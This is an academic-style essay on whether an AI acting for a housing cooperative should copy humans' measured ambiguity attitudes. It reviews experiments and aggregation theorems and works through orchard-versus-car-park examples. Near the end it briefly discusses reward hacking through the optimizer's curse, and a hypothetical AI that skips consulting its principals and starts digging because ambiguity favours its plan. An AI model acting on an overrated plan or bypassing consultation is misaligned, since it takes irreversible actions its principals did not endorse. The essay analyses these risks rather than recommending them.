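In a 2024 study, Anantanasuwong, Kouwenberg and co-authors asked 295 Dutch investors to bet on the prices of four investments: a company share they knew, the Amsterdam index, a world share index and Bitcoin. Investors who were more averse to ambiguity about one investment tended to be more averse to ambiguity about the others, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.74. The amount of ambiguity they perceived was less strongly correlated across investments, at between 0.35 and 0.55. Von Gaudecker and colleagues cite this study in support of their own.

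These correlations come from a single session, so they may partly reflect repeated mistakes. The most common mistake was choosing the known odds in every row of a list, which makes a person look strongly averse to whatever the list is about. Even so, the results fit those from the Dutch panel, in which aversion also carried over better than perceived ambiguity.

The investor study also helps explain the effect of felt competence. *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity* (Klingebiel and Zhu, 2023) describes a 1991 experiment by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky in which people were more willing to bet on ambiguous events when they felt they knew the subject well. Among the investors, knowledge seemed to affect mainly how much ambiguity they perceived. Average δ was 0.64 for the familiar share and between 0.72 and 0.75 for the other investments. Investors with more financial knowledge also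 perceived less ambiguity, but they weren't clearly less averse to it. However, the investors were somewhat more averse to ambiguity about the world index than about the familiar share.

If competence works mainly through δ, an AI shouldn't copy the effect of competence on people's δ. The members of the cooperative may feel highly competent to judge what they want, but the AI has read only their emails, so its δ should reflect its own knowledge.

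### Rare events and losses

The *fourfold pattern* is the strongest reason to doubt that one attitude applies everywhere. People tend to avoid ambiguity about likely gains and unlikely losses, and to seek it for unlikely gains and likely losses. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019) describes this as a shift between fear and hope. People fear that the true odds of a likely gain are worse than they seem, and hope that the odds of an unlikely one are better.

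Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found all four parts of the pattern in bets on stock indexes. This rules out any theory in which people dislike ambiguity everywhere, but it doesn't rule out a constant α. We have already seen that a person with a fixed α avoids ambiguity about a gain only if α is greater than 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of winning. For losses, the calculation is similar:

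1. Let *p* be the person's best estimate of the chance of losing a fixed sum.
2. In the worst case the loss is certain, and in the best case it is impossible.
3. The scoring rule therefore treats the bet like a known chance of losing equal to (1 − δ)*p* + δα.
4. This is greater than *p*, so the person avoids the ambiguity, whenever α is greater than *p*.

Someone with an α of 0.56 would therefore avoid ambiguity about a 10% chance of losing and seek it about a 90% chance. These preferences reverse for gains, so a single α produces all four. Baillon and Bleichrodt found that the α-maxmin rule fitted their data reasonably well, but prospect theory, which treats gains and losses separately, fitted better.

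At even chances, a constant α predicts the same attitude to gains and losses, but the American and 30-country studies both found less aversion for losses. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) tested this difference with 501 participants, each of whom faced only one kind of bet. Everyone received €20 at the start, so they could lose real money. They first chose between a bag of coloured chips with known contents and one with unknown contents. They then made a list of choices in which the known odds gradually changed, which Kocher and colleagues used to identify people who clearly weren't neutral.

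| Bet | Everyone: chose the unknown bag | Clearly not neutral: chose the unknown bag |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% of 72 | 15.4% of 26 |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% of 73 | 64.7% of 17 |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% of 71 | 71.4% of 21 |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% of 73 | 28.0% of 25 |

The fourfold pattern is clear only in the last column, which contains few people. In each of these bets, between 63% and 78% of participants counted as neutral, but some of them probably had mild preferences. When the bet was a 10% chance of losing, about four in five of the people outside the last column chose the unknown bag, and truly indifferent people would have no reason to favour it so heavily.

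Most real decisions can end in either a gain or a loss, so Kocher and colleagues also tested mixed bets. One gave participants a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10, much like the orchard plan, which scores +100 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1. In the direct choice, 58% of the 69 participants preferred the unknown bag, which isn't significantly different from half. In the list, participants were slightly averse to the unknown bag, and the median participant treated it like a known 12% chance of losing.

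An AI that treated the orchard hypothesis that way would value the orchard plan at 0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 100 = 76 points. With the average American α and δ, it would act as though the chance of the bad outcome were about 28%, and the plan would be worth 43 points. The highest chance of losing on the list was 25%, which may have kept the answers low. Still, the gap between 76 and 43 is a good reason to measure attitudes with bets that resemble the decision the AI will face.

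### A little ambiguity and a lot

Attitudes also depend on how much ambiguity there is. Klingebiel and Zhu gave each of 98 students 11 covered urns, each holding 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. The students saw the results of one to 12 random draws from each of ten urns, but had no further information about the other one. A correct bet paid €20.

Klingebiel and Zhu measured the amount of ambiguity by how widely the plausible chances of drawing red were spread. If *n* draws have produced *y* red balls, and every mixture was equally likely at the start, the variance of that chance is approximately:

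**(*y* + 1)(*n* − *y* + 1) ÷ [(*n* + 2)²(*n* + 3)]**

This is about 0.056 after one draw and 0.017 after 12 draws, six red and six black. The aversion index averaged 0.16 for the urn without a sample and 0.09 for the sampled urns. Judging by the trend across the sampled urns, going from one draw to 12 would lower the index by about 0.10.

A fixed α could explain that fall, because more information reduces δ, which reduces the index. But it can't explain a change of sign. When α is above ½, the index stays positive however small δ becomes. Yet the lines that Klingebiel and Zhu fitted to each student's answers suggested that 40 of the 98 liked slight ambiguity but disliked larger amounts. Another nine showed the reverse, and the remaining 49 didn't switch. For the 40, the average switching point was a variance of 0.018.

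Some of these switches are probably due to chance, since each line is based on only ten answers and differences in the amount of ambiguity explained only 2% of the overall variation in answers. But if many people do switch, no single α describes them. Suppose the AI's 90% estimate for the housing hypothesis were based on evidence as strong as eight draws that were all red. The formula gives a variance of about 0.008, which is low enough for many of the 40 to seek ambiguity, though they would avoid it after a single draw.

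Klingebiel and Zhu think policymakers and analysts could use this pattern to predict people's attitudes in new situations. When they predicted a student's aversion to one urn from the other nine sampled urns, the typical error was between 0.12 and 0.20, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 when they used only the urn without a sample. The comparison favors their method because nine answers contain less noise than one. But it still suggests that Ellsberg's unknown urn, about which people know almost nothing, is a poor guide to decisions where they have some evidence.

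### Health and higher stakes

Health economists often assume ambiguity aversion in their models. Kocher and colleagues mention work by Michael Hoy and co-authors that uses it to explain why few people take free genetic tests, but warn that such models often concern rare events and losses, where people may not be ambiguity averse. Klingebiel and Zhu cite a 2017 study that comes closer to measurement. It examined readiness to act on a diagnosis, though the physicians in it were hypothetical. They consider its results consistent with a personal threshold, but the results don't show that a real physician's threshold for diagnoses would predict how she bets on an urn.

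The Dutch panel provides some evidence that attitudes measured with €20 bets are related to how people invest thousands of euros of their own savings. The averse type were 23 percentage points less likely than the near-neutral type to own risky assets such as shares. The gap fell to 8 points after von Gaudecker and colleagues allowed for differences in wealth, education, numeracy, risk aversion and other characteristics, which is still substantial given that only 20% of the whole sample owned such assets.

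However, the bets and the savings both involved financial markets, so this is evidence that attitudes carry over to higher stakes within the same subject. Owning shares may also make people more comfortable with bets on a share index. *Ambiguity attitudes* (Trautmann and van de Kuilen, 2015) reviewed the earlier experiments and found mixed evidence that measured attitudes predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The policymakers at the Paris climate conference dealt with high stakes at work, but the experiment measured their attitudes with urns and a €50 prize.

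### Choosing for someone else

An AI acts for other people, so attitudes people show only when choosing for themselves might be the wrong ones to copy. The few direct comparisons suggest that people treat ambiguity much the same way whether they choose for themselves or for others. In *Ambiguity attitudes in decisions for others*, König-Kersting and Trautmann (2016) found that people choosing for somebody else showed the usual pattern of avoiding ambiguity about moderately likely gains and seeking it for unlikely ones, whether or not they were accountable for their choices. *Ambiguity attitudes in the loss domain* (2018) reports no systematic difference between choices for oneself and for others when money could be lost.

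These results remove one objection to copying, since people don't seem to become neutral when they act for others. But they don't show that people defer to the attitudes of those they represent, because an agent who applied her own attitude to someone else's money would produce the same pattern.

Some ambiguity aversion may come from a fear of looking foolish. *Collective choices under ambiguity* (Levati, Napel and Soraperra, 2017) describes earlier experiments in which people avoided ambiguity more when their peers were watching, or when others would be present as they learned the true odds. In another experiment, aversion fell significantly when nobody could judge the participants' choices. An AI that copied a person's aversion might therefore also copy the part that comes from her fear of looking foolish, even when sorting files that nobody else will see.

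People can also use ambiguity as an excuse. *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving* (Garcia, Massoni and Villeval, 2019) reports that people in a laboratory experiment gave less when the costs or benefits of a donation were ambiguous, because the doubt let them do so without feeling guilty. Known risks had a similar effect. If an AI learned its caution from choices like these, it could mistake selfishness for an attitude to ambiguity.

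In *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, Brian Jabarian (2020) doubts that anyone should be ambiguity-averse on other people's behalf. He criticises Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve's theory of how to treat people fairly when probabilities are unknown. He applies the theory to health care choices and then to a two-stage version of Ellsberg's experiment, where he thinks it recommends an option that is both morally and rationally wrong. If he is right, the fact that people carry their aversion over to choices for others is no reason for an AI to do the same.

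### From facts to values

All the bets so far concern facts, such as the colour of a ball or the temperature next winter. Doubt about values can remain even when all the facts are known. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know whether she has a duty to buy them.

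Ordinary people seem to distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values. Theisen and Germar (2024), in *Uncertain facts or uncertain values?*, tested whether people do this in moral judgements. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, reports that they do, much as philosophers would expect. His example of the first kind is a truck driver who isn't sure whether anyone is standing in the road. His example of the second is a diner who isn't sure whether animals have a moral status that makes it wrong to eat them.

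People may also think that the two kinds of doubt call for different responses. In another of Theisen's studies, people didn't regard moral ignorance as an excuse for doing wrong. He takes this as a reason to doubt that they think uncertainty about values should affect moral decisions at all. The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion, because someone can blame a person for acting on a mistaken value and still want her to be careful when she is unsure. But the finding does weaken the assumption that people would treat moral doubt like doubt about the contents of an urn.

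Philosophers disagree about whether attitudes to factual uncertainty should carry over to moral uncertainty. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* discusses the view that we ought to treat the two more or less alike. One worry is that values may not be comparable across moral theories, for lack of a common scale. This problem doesn't arise when people bet on draws from urns for cash prizes, so their attitudes to those bets can't help to solve it.

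The AI's uncertainty has features of both kinds. Whether the cooperative's members treasure their orchard is a fact about them, so the AI's position is closer to the truck driver's than to the diner's. This is the best reason to hope that attitudes measured with bets will carry over. But if the members haven't decided how much an orchard matters compared with homes for 20 families, there may be no settled fact for the AI to discover, which would make its uncertainty more like Alice's.

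Research on attitudes to uncertain values has barely begun. In a doctoral thesis, Jabarian (2023) used surveys to establish that people are uncertain about values. *Ethical decision-making under empirical and moral uncertainty* (Theisen, Germar and Funke, 2020) compares the roles of the two kinds of uncertainty in ethical decisions. Neither study provides a value for α. A few searches found no experiment that measured a pessimism weight over uncertain values, though one may exist.

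The AI's problem is closer to the one studied in experiments on *interpersonal uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about how a choice affects other people's well-being. Economists have varied how unsure people are about these effects and estimated how strongly they dislike being unsure. To justify copying measured human attitudes to ambiguity, a developer would also need to know whether the people who dislike this uncertainty are the same people who avoid betting on urns with unknown contents.

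An experimenter could test whether attitudes carry over by using values that somebody can check. Suppose a stranger secretly ranks a playground, a row of trees and more parking as improvements to her street. Participants then bet on which she ranked first. Bets on the three possible answers and their complements are enough to calculate aversion and insensitivity with the method for real events, and the same participants could also bet on coloured balls drawn from an urn. In a second stage, they could choose an improvement for the stranger without seeing her ranking, so that a mistake would give her an improvement she wanted less instead of losing them €20. If people's caution in that choice were only weakly related to their bets on the balls, a developer would have no good reason to base α on urn experiments.

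## Combining the attitudes of many principals

Even if people's attitudes to ambiguity carried over perfectly from urns to values, the AI would still have to combine the attitudes of the cooperative's members. An AI that books flights for a million users can give each user a separate pessimism weight, α. The cooperative's AI has to build on the orchard for everyone or for no one, so it needs a single ranking of the plans. The members may disagree about which results they want, how cautious to be, or both.

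The usual minimum standard for a group's ranking is the *Pareto principle*, which requires the group to prefer one plan to another whenever every member does. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that when the members and the group all maximise expected utility with known probabilities, this principle makes the group's score a weighted sum of the members' scores. This method fails when the probabilities are ambiguous and people aren't neutral about the ambiguity.

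### Two pessimists and a compromise

Suppose two members, Ines and Omar, are deciding what to do with a spare plot. Ines gives a playground 100 points and a garden 0, while Omar gives the garden 100 and the playground 0. They could apply for permission for both and build whichever the council allows. Nobody knows how the council will decide, so each starts from even odds but doesn't trust them. Both have a perceived ambiguity, δ, of 0.4 and an α of 0.7. They could also build a small playground beside a small garden, which needs no permission and is worth 45 points to each.

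1. By the scoring rule, applying is worth 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 100) = 42 points to each of them. Both prefer the compromise.
2. The group's score for a definite result is the average of the members' scores. This is 50 for the playground, 50 for the garden and 45 for the compromise.
3. Applying leads to the playground or the garden, so it gives the group 50 points whatever the council decides. The group faces no ambiguity, and its own α makes no difference.
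4. The group therefore ranks applying above the compromise, although neither member does.

Giving Ines more weight than Omar doesn't solve the problem, because we can always find two other results that the group scores equally and the members rank in opposite orders, then repeat the steps with those. The conflict disappears only if one of them gets all the weight. The same conflict arises for people who like ambiguity. With an α of 0.3, Ines and Omar would each value applying at 58 points and prefer it to a compromise worth 55, but the group would choose the compromise.

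### The general result

Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, proved that the difficulty is general. They make four main assumptions:

- Every member, and the group, has a complete and consistent ranking of the plans.
- There is a set of plans, such as those with definite results, that involve no ambiguity. Members and group alike treat known gambles over these plans as expected utility theory requires.
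- Tastes differ enough that, for each member, there are two such plans that only that member cares to choose between.
- The group's ranking satisfies the Pareto principle.

Let V(f) be the value a person gives to plan f, and let E be an uncertain event. A number *k* measures the person's attitude to the ambiguity of E:

**V(f if E, g if not) + V(g if E, f if not) − V(f) − V(g) = *k* × |V(f) − V(g)|**

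If f is the playground and g is the garden, the left side for Ines is 42 + 42 − 100 − 0 = −16, so her *k* is −0.16. For someone neutral to ambiguity, *k* is zero. Under the scoring rule, *k* is −δ(2α − 1), the negative of the aversion index from the measurement studies.

Under these assumptions, the group's value V₀ for plans that depend on E must have this form:

**V₀ = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ + a constant**

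None of the weights λ can be negative, and at least one must be positive. If two members both have positive weights, *k* has to be zero for both. A member who isn't neutral can therefore have a positive weight only if everyone else's weight is zero, in which case that member decides everything.

This can happen even when the members have the same attitudes. Ines and Omar share the same probabilities, δ and α. Gajdos and colleagues note that identical beliefs are enough for aggregation to work under expected utility, but not here. Their result covers the α-maxmin family, and they give an example of the same failure under the smooth rule that the climate economists used, so a developer can't avoid the problem by switching from one to the other.

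One response is to average the members' values for every plan, including the uncertain ones. Applying is then worth 42 to the group and the compromise 45, so the group prefers the compromise, as both members do. But the group still scores the playground and the garden at 50 each, so it has rejected a plan whose result it would have scored higher whatever the council decided. An AI that worked this way would satisfy the Pareto principle but violate *dominance*, the rule that a plan with a better result in every case is a better plan. That seems a serious drawback, especially for a system that has to explain its decisions.

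### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Another response is to ask why the members' agreement should bind the group. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin attacked the Pareto principle on this point in *Spurious unanimity and the Pareto principle* (Mongin 2005), first presented in 1997. In his example, some inhabitants of a poor country favour a bridge to a richer neighbour because they expect it to end their old way of life, which they would be glad to lose. Others could favour the bridge because they love the old way of life and expect it to survive. Mongin calls this agreement for conflicting reasons *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives a planner no reason to build.

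His example depends on people having different beliefs. Ines and Omar have the same beliefs, but their agreement also looks spurious. Ines dislikes applying because the council might choose the garden, and Omar dislikes it because it might choose the playground. Each is guarding against the result the other most wants, and the two results can't both happen.

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, show how the same thing happens between two politicians, Ann and Bob. A reform gives Ann 30 points in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both of them 0. They agree that the probability of Ann's good state is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. The reform is worth 10 points to Ann if the probability is 0.8, and 10 points to Bob if it is 0.2, so neither is willing to say that the status quo is at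 least as good. Yet the reform's average score is −20 in both states, so a planner would be mistaken to treat their shared hesitation as a verdict against the status quo.

### What a group can inherit

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, keep a weaker version of the Pareto principle. They count a member's preference only if it is *unambiguous*, meaning that the preferred plan has the higher expected value under every probability the member finds plausible. Ines's preference for the compromise doesn't count, because with her δ the chance of the playground could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, so applying could be worth from 30 to 70 points to her. The group is therefore free to apply.

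They illustrate the consequences with a European climate policy. Suppose the French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under the policy is between 10% and 50%, and the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%.

- If the European Commission respects every unambiguous preference the two governments share, it can use only probabilities that both find plausible, from 40% to 50%. If the ranges didn't overlap, it would have to ignore one of the governments.
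- If it respects only agreements about plans whose possible results both governments value in the same way, it can use any weighted average of their probabilities, from 10% to 60%. This works even when the ranges don't overlap.

In both cases the Commission's scores are a weighted sum of the governments' scores. The members' tastes and beliefs therefore constrain the group, but their attitudes to ambiguity don't. Danan and colleagues show that almost any consistent way of choosing among the remaining plans amounts to mixing the worst and best cases, with a weight that may vary from plan to plan. Their conditions don't link that weight to the members' own, so a group whose members all had an α of 0.9 could use 0.2 and still satisfy them.

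Later work has made the first of these options look fragile. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura 2025) lets people regard some probabilities as more plausible than others. Overlapping ranges are then no longer enough. If the French found 45% most plausible and the British found 46% most plausible, the Commission would still have to ignore one of them. The second option is too permissive, because it lets a planner pick a convenient probability from the permitted range. To prevent this, Kurata and Nakamura would require the planner to keep at least one weighted average of every combination of the members' probabilities.

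Even a group of ambiguity-neutral people can face ambiguity, because they may disagree about the probabilities. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), the group considers only weighted averages of its members' probabilities, so all of its ambiguity comes from their disagreement. The group judges each plan by its worst case among these averages, but this α of 1 is an assumption about the group and does not come from its members' attitudes.

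### Three members and one orchard

The attitudes of members who want the same results are much easier to combine, and averaging works. Gajdos and colleagues' theorem applies only when members' tastes differ. Suppose three members accept the AI's δ of 0.4 and its scores and probabilities for the orchard plan, but have αs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The plan is worth 64, 48 and 16 points to them, and the car park is worth 40 to all three.

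| Rule | α | Value of the orchard plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.57 | 43 | orchard, narrowly |
| Median | 0.50 | 48 | orchard |
| Most cautious member | 0.90 | 16 | car park |
| Permitted range | 0.30 to 0.90 | 16 to 64 | undecided |

All four rules respect unanimity here. The difference between two plans' values is linear in α, so a plan that has the higher value at both 0.3 and 0.9 also has it everywhere in between. Unanimity only requires the group's α to lie within the members' range.

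The mean takes account of how strongly each member feels, but a small change in one member's α can change the result. If the most cautious member exaggerates and reports an α of 1, the mean rises to exactly 0.60 and the plans tie. A measurement error of 0.1 in anyone's α could have the same effect, and errors of that size are common. The median is less sensitive to such changes. It also gives the same answer as a majority vote between any two plans, which here is the orchard plan because two of the three members prefer it. But it would give that answer even if the third member's α were 1 and she dreaded the decision.

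Following a group's most cautious member gives that person a veto, and the larger the group, the more cautious that person is likely to be. If αs are spread as the American estimates suggest, about three in four randomly chosen groups of ten would include someone with an α above 0.9. An AI with millions of users would end up following maximin.

With a permitted range, the AI acts when every α in the range favours the same plan, and otherwise asks the members or falls back on a default. Here it would have to ask. If the members agreed to limit the range to 0.3–0.5, the orchard plan would be worth at least 48 points and the AI could build. Unlike the mean and the median, this rule makes the disagreement visible, but it is useful only if somebody is available to settle the cases it leaves open.

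### When nobody knows the members' attitudes

All these rules assume that someone has measured the members' attitudes. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. The reason given is that it is better to be too careful with other people's prospects than too bold.

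Her theory of risk gives less weight to benefits that arrive only in the better cases. In one example, a person with a safe job worth 4 points could join a start-up that is sure to be worth at least 1 point. There is an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of another 1. The start-up's expected value is 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, so a risk-neutral person would choose it. A cautious person might square each probability, which lowers the value to about 3.10, and keep the safe job.

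Buchak distinguishes coherent attitudes from reasonable ones. Someone who gives up most of life's pleasures because she might have an accident on the way to them can be coherent, but she is unreasonable because she places too much importance on the worst case. The rule therefore doesn't automatically lead to maximin, though somebody has to say where reasonable caution ends. In the orchard example, the exact limit hardly matters, because the builders go to the car park under any limit above an α of 0.60.

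Applying the rule to ambiguity extends it, and the extended rule can override a preference that everyone shares. If all three members really had an α of 0.5, they would all want the flats on the orchard, but an AI that assumed 0.9 would overrule them. A related objection has been made to Buchak's own use of the rule, in which she imagines people choosing how to distribute goods without knowing who they will be, and concludes that the interests of the worse-off should count for more. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that her approach, extended to uncertain prospects, recommends some choices that go against everyone's preferences and some that guarantee a worse distribution. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) rejects her assumption that people in that position should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

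The rule is most attractive when the AI knows little and can correct the result later. Choosing the car park leaves the orchard standing, so members who turn out to be bolder can still build on the orchard.

### One user or thousands

So far the AI has faced one decision for one group. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whose decision an artificial agent is making, and calls this the *moral proxy problem*. The agent could stand in for a user who faces a single choice, or for a designer or regulator who settles thousands of similar choices at once. Thoma argues that the two views support different attitudes to risk.

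Thoma's main example is a rescue centre that can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, and has an equal chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But suppose a designer has to settle 100 such choices in the same way. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so the caution that seemed reasonable in one rescue would almost certainly lead to more deaths across all 100.

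Users live with the results, may bear the blame, and can reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept, so it is natural to let them choose their own settings. But designers determine thousands of outcomes and can hardly ignore their combined effect. Thoma doesn't think we can avoid the question by saying that users and designers share responsibility, because someone still has to decide whether to treat the problem as one choice or many. Taking the designer's view also gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make.

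If the designer's view is right, there seems to be no need to combine attitudes, because the AI should be neutral whatever its users are like. But Thoma assumes that the agent knows the probabilities and that the outcomes are independent. Both assumptions may be false for an AI that is unsure of its principals' values.

### Mistakes that don't average out

Suppose the rescue centre estimates a 50% chance of success, but the true chance is 30%. Gambling 100 times would then save 90 people on average, and it would save fewer than the safe policy about 78% of the time. More repetitions would make gambling even more likely to save fewer people, because repetition averages out luck but doesn't correct a wrong estimate.

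The same is true of the orchard if a developer supplies one AI to 1,000 cooperatives, each choosing between orchard and car park. The AI's range of 6% to 46% then applies to the share of cooperatives whose members treasure their trees. The scoring rule therefore gives building on the orchards the same value per cooperative as before. The choice still switches at an α of 0.60, so under this rule, having thousands of users is no reason to ignore α.

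Thoma's argument does hold if the AI's errors are unrelated. If the AI underestimates how much one cooperative values trees and overestimates it for the next, the errors largely cancel and the average rate stays near 10%. The developer can then drop the extreme rates from the range, so the value of α makes little difference.

The argument fails if the errors have a common cause. For example, the AI might misread polite indifference in questionnaires as consent in every cooperative. The table shows the probability that building on every orchard will score less in total than building on every car park. It compares the two extremes, with a 10% chance in each cooperative that the members treasure the orchard.

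| Number of cooperatives | Unrelated mistakes | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 100 | less than one in a million | 10% |

Most real cases will be somewhere between the two. If ρ is the correlation between the results in any two cooperatives and *n* is the number of cooperatives, the standard deviation of the average score is:

**60 × √[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *n*]**

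With 1,000 cooperatives, this is about 2 points when ρ is zero and about 27 when ρ is 0.2. Adding more cooperatives would hardly reduce the second figure.

Mistakes about values seem especially likely to be shared across copies of an AI. A thousand human managers would misjudge their members in different ways, but the copies have the same training and may misread people in the same direction. A developer who takes the designer's view is therefore making one large, ambiguous bet as well as many small ones. The developer can't determine how cautious to be about the large bet from the members' αs, because no member was asked about 1,000 orchards.

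A shared mistake also takes less investigation to discover. If one mistake would affect all 1,000 cooperatives, a conclusive answer from any of them applies to the rest, so it is worth up to 14,000 points to a neutral AI instead of 14. The developer could build in one cooperative first, or ask its members, before sending diggers to the other 999.

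## What a weight measured on people would do inside an AI

Suppose the AI's developer sets aside the problems of measuring and combining attitudes, and gives the AI the American averages, an α of 0.56 and a δ of 0.40. Building on the orchard (Action A) then scores 88 − 80 × 0.56 = 43.2 points. Building on the car park (Action B) scores 40, so the AI chooses the orchard. A neutral AI would put A ahead by 40 points, so using the American averages removes 92% of that lead without changing the decision. If the AI instead copied a principal with an α of 0.65, A would score 36 and the AI would not build there.

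In this example the AI considers only two hypotheses, and neither gives any action a score outside the range from −100 to +100.

### Adding one unlikely hypothesis

Suppose the housing hypothesis keeps its probability of 0.9, the orchard hypothesis drops to 0.099, and the remaining 0.001 goes to something new. Under the *memorial* hypothesis, the members regard the trees as a memorial to their founder, and felling them scores −10,000. Under the *mission* hypothesis, the members see new flats as the cooperative's whole purpose, and building them on the orchard scores +10,000. The car park plan still scores 40 under every hypothesis.

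| Added hypothesis | Expected value of A | Value of A with the American α and δ | The AI builds on the orchard if α is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 43.2 | below 0.60 |
| Memorial | 70.1 | about −2,180 | below 0.01 |
| Mission | 90.1 | about 1,790 | below 0.99 |
| Both, at 0.001 each | 80.2 | about −430 | below 0.501 |

The memorial hypothesis lowers A's expected value by only 10 points, because it is improbable. But it also becomes A's worst case, and the AI then acts as though the hypothesis had a probability of more than 22%. With either hypothesis alone on the list, nearly everyone's α leads to the same choice, so the developer doesn't need the survey. With both on the list, the choice depends on whether α is slightly above or below ½. Relying on the survey is then risky, because the order of its questions could move α from about 0.50 to 0.62.

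People's α comes from bets that avoid this problem. In the American survey, the experimenters fixed the worst case at winning nothing and the best at winning $15, so respondents didn't have to consider whether anything worse could happen. An α of 0.56 therefore describes how people weigh a known worst case and a known best case when they don't know the chances of either, but not how they would decide which cases to take seriously.

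*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example closer to the AI's position. A player can see ten marbles in a transparent box, so she knows the chance of drawing each colour, but she doesn't know what a blue marble pays. It could be −1, 0, +1 or any other amount. A worst-case rule can't value the box until somebody decides which payoffs are possible. In the paper's account, the size and contents of the set of hypotheses determine the amount of ambiguity, and learning removes it by bringing the hypotheses into agreement. Learning would help the AI only where its evidence bears on the disagreement between hypotheses.

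A developer could try to recreate the conditions of the survey by limiting the scores. If no action can score below −100 under any hypothesis, the memorial hypothesis has the same effect as the orchard hypothesis, and A's score returns to 43.2. But with a limit of −115, A scores 39.8 and the AI chooses the car park. The developer could instead rescale every hypothesis so that its best plan scores 100 and its worst scores 0, like winning and losing a bet. Desecrating a memorial would then count for no more than losing some fruit trees. In both cases the developer's choice of scale matters at least as much as the principals' α.

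### Searching for high scores

When an AI searches through thousands of plans, it tends to pick one it has overrated. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. Searching for high-scoring answers leads to reward hacking in a similar way. How badly the curse affects the AI depends on the scoring rule.

Suppose the AI considers 1,000 plans, each truly worth 40 points to the members. It has ten equally probable value hypotheses. Each hypothesis scores every plan with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The table shows the winning plan's approximate score.

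| Rule | Score of the winning plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case only | 41 | 40 |
| Expected value | 60 | 40 |
| American α and δ | 60 | 40 |
| Best case only | 117 | 40 |

The worst-case rule gives a plan a high score only if all ten hypotheses overrate it, which rarely happens, while the best-case rule does so if even one overrates it. The American values do no better than neutrality because an α near ½ gives the most favorable error almost as much weight as the least favorable one.

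Large errors make the human weights worse than neutrality. Suppose the earlier hypothesis that the members want the orchard covered in marble has a probability of one in a million, and that laying the marble scores −100 under both of the original hypotheses. A neutral AI would prefer laying the marble to building on the orchard only if the marble hypothesis gave it a score above about 180 million. With the American α and δ, a score of about 714 is enough, provided that the scores of the other plans stay within their old ranges.

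This is because the best case gets a weight of δ × (1 − α), or 0.176, however improbable it is. The worst case gets a slightly larger weight, but that does little to protect the AI, because a search selects plans whose value has been overestimated. A bettor who is hopeful about an unknown box doesn't face this danger, since the box can pay at most $15.

### Copying someone who likes ambiguity

About 42% of Americans have an α below ½, if the bell-shaped approximation is right. To be consistent, a developer who copies people's attitudes has to copy those people's attitudes too. In the earlier example of a divided group, some cooperative members had an α of 0.05. With a δ of 0.40, an AI acting for one of them values the orchard plan at 84 points, and would lay the marble if doing so scored 385 under the marble hypothesis.

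It would also ask fewer questions. Consider again a question that would settle whether the members want housing or treasure the trees. For any α below 0.60, its value to the AI is:

**8.4 + 56α**

This is about 40 points at the American average and about 11 at an α of 0.05, compared with 14 for a neutral AI. If asking would delay the work and lose 12 points, the AI set to the American average and the neutral one would still ask. The AI that likes ambiguity would start digging, because a clear answer would remove the doubt that makes the orchard plan attractive to it.

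These members probably don't want this. Someone who picks the unknown box may enjoy gambling or think she is lucky, and all she can lose is the chance of a small prize. If she learned that the same preference made the AI less likely to consult her, she might well withdraw her permission to copy that preference. A supporter of copying could accept this, since the most defensible version of the view defers only to attitudes that people endorse on reflection.

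### Can a developer limit the copying?

One reply is to copy people's attitudes only within limits, such as a minimum α. The table shows what an AI at that minimum would do about the marble, with δ still at 0.40.

| Minimum α | Score at which the AI lays the marble | Americans whose own α is below the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 640 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 1,300 | 73% |
| 0.90 | 3,400 | 87% |
| 1 | never | nearly everyone |

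A minimum α of ½ excludes people who like ambiguity, but it hardly protects the AI from a mistaken hypothesis. A minimum of 0.90 offers more protection, but it replaces the measured weight of most of the population, and a thorough search could still find a plan that scores 3,400 under some hypothesis. Only an α of 1 removes the danger, and fixing α at 1 would leave no role for the human measurements.

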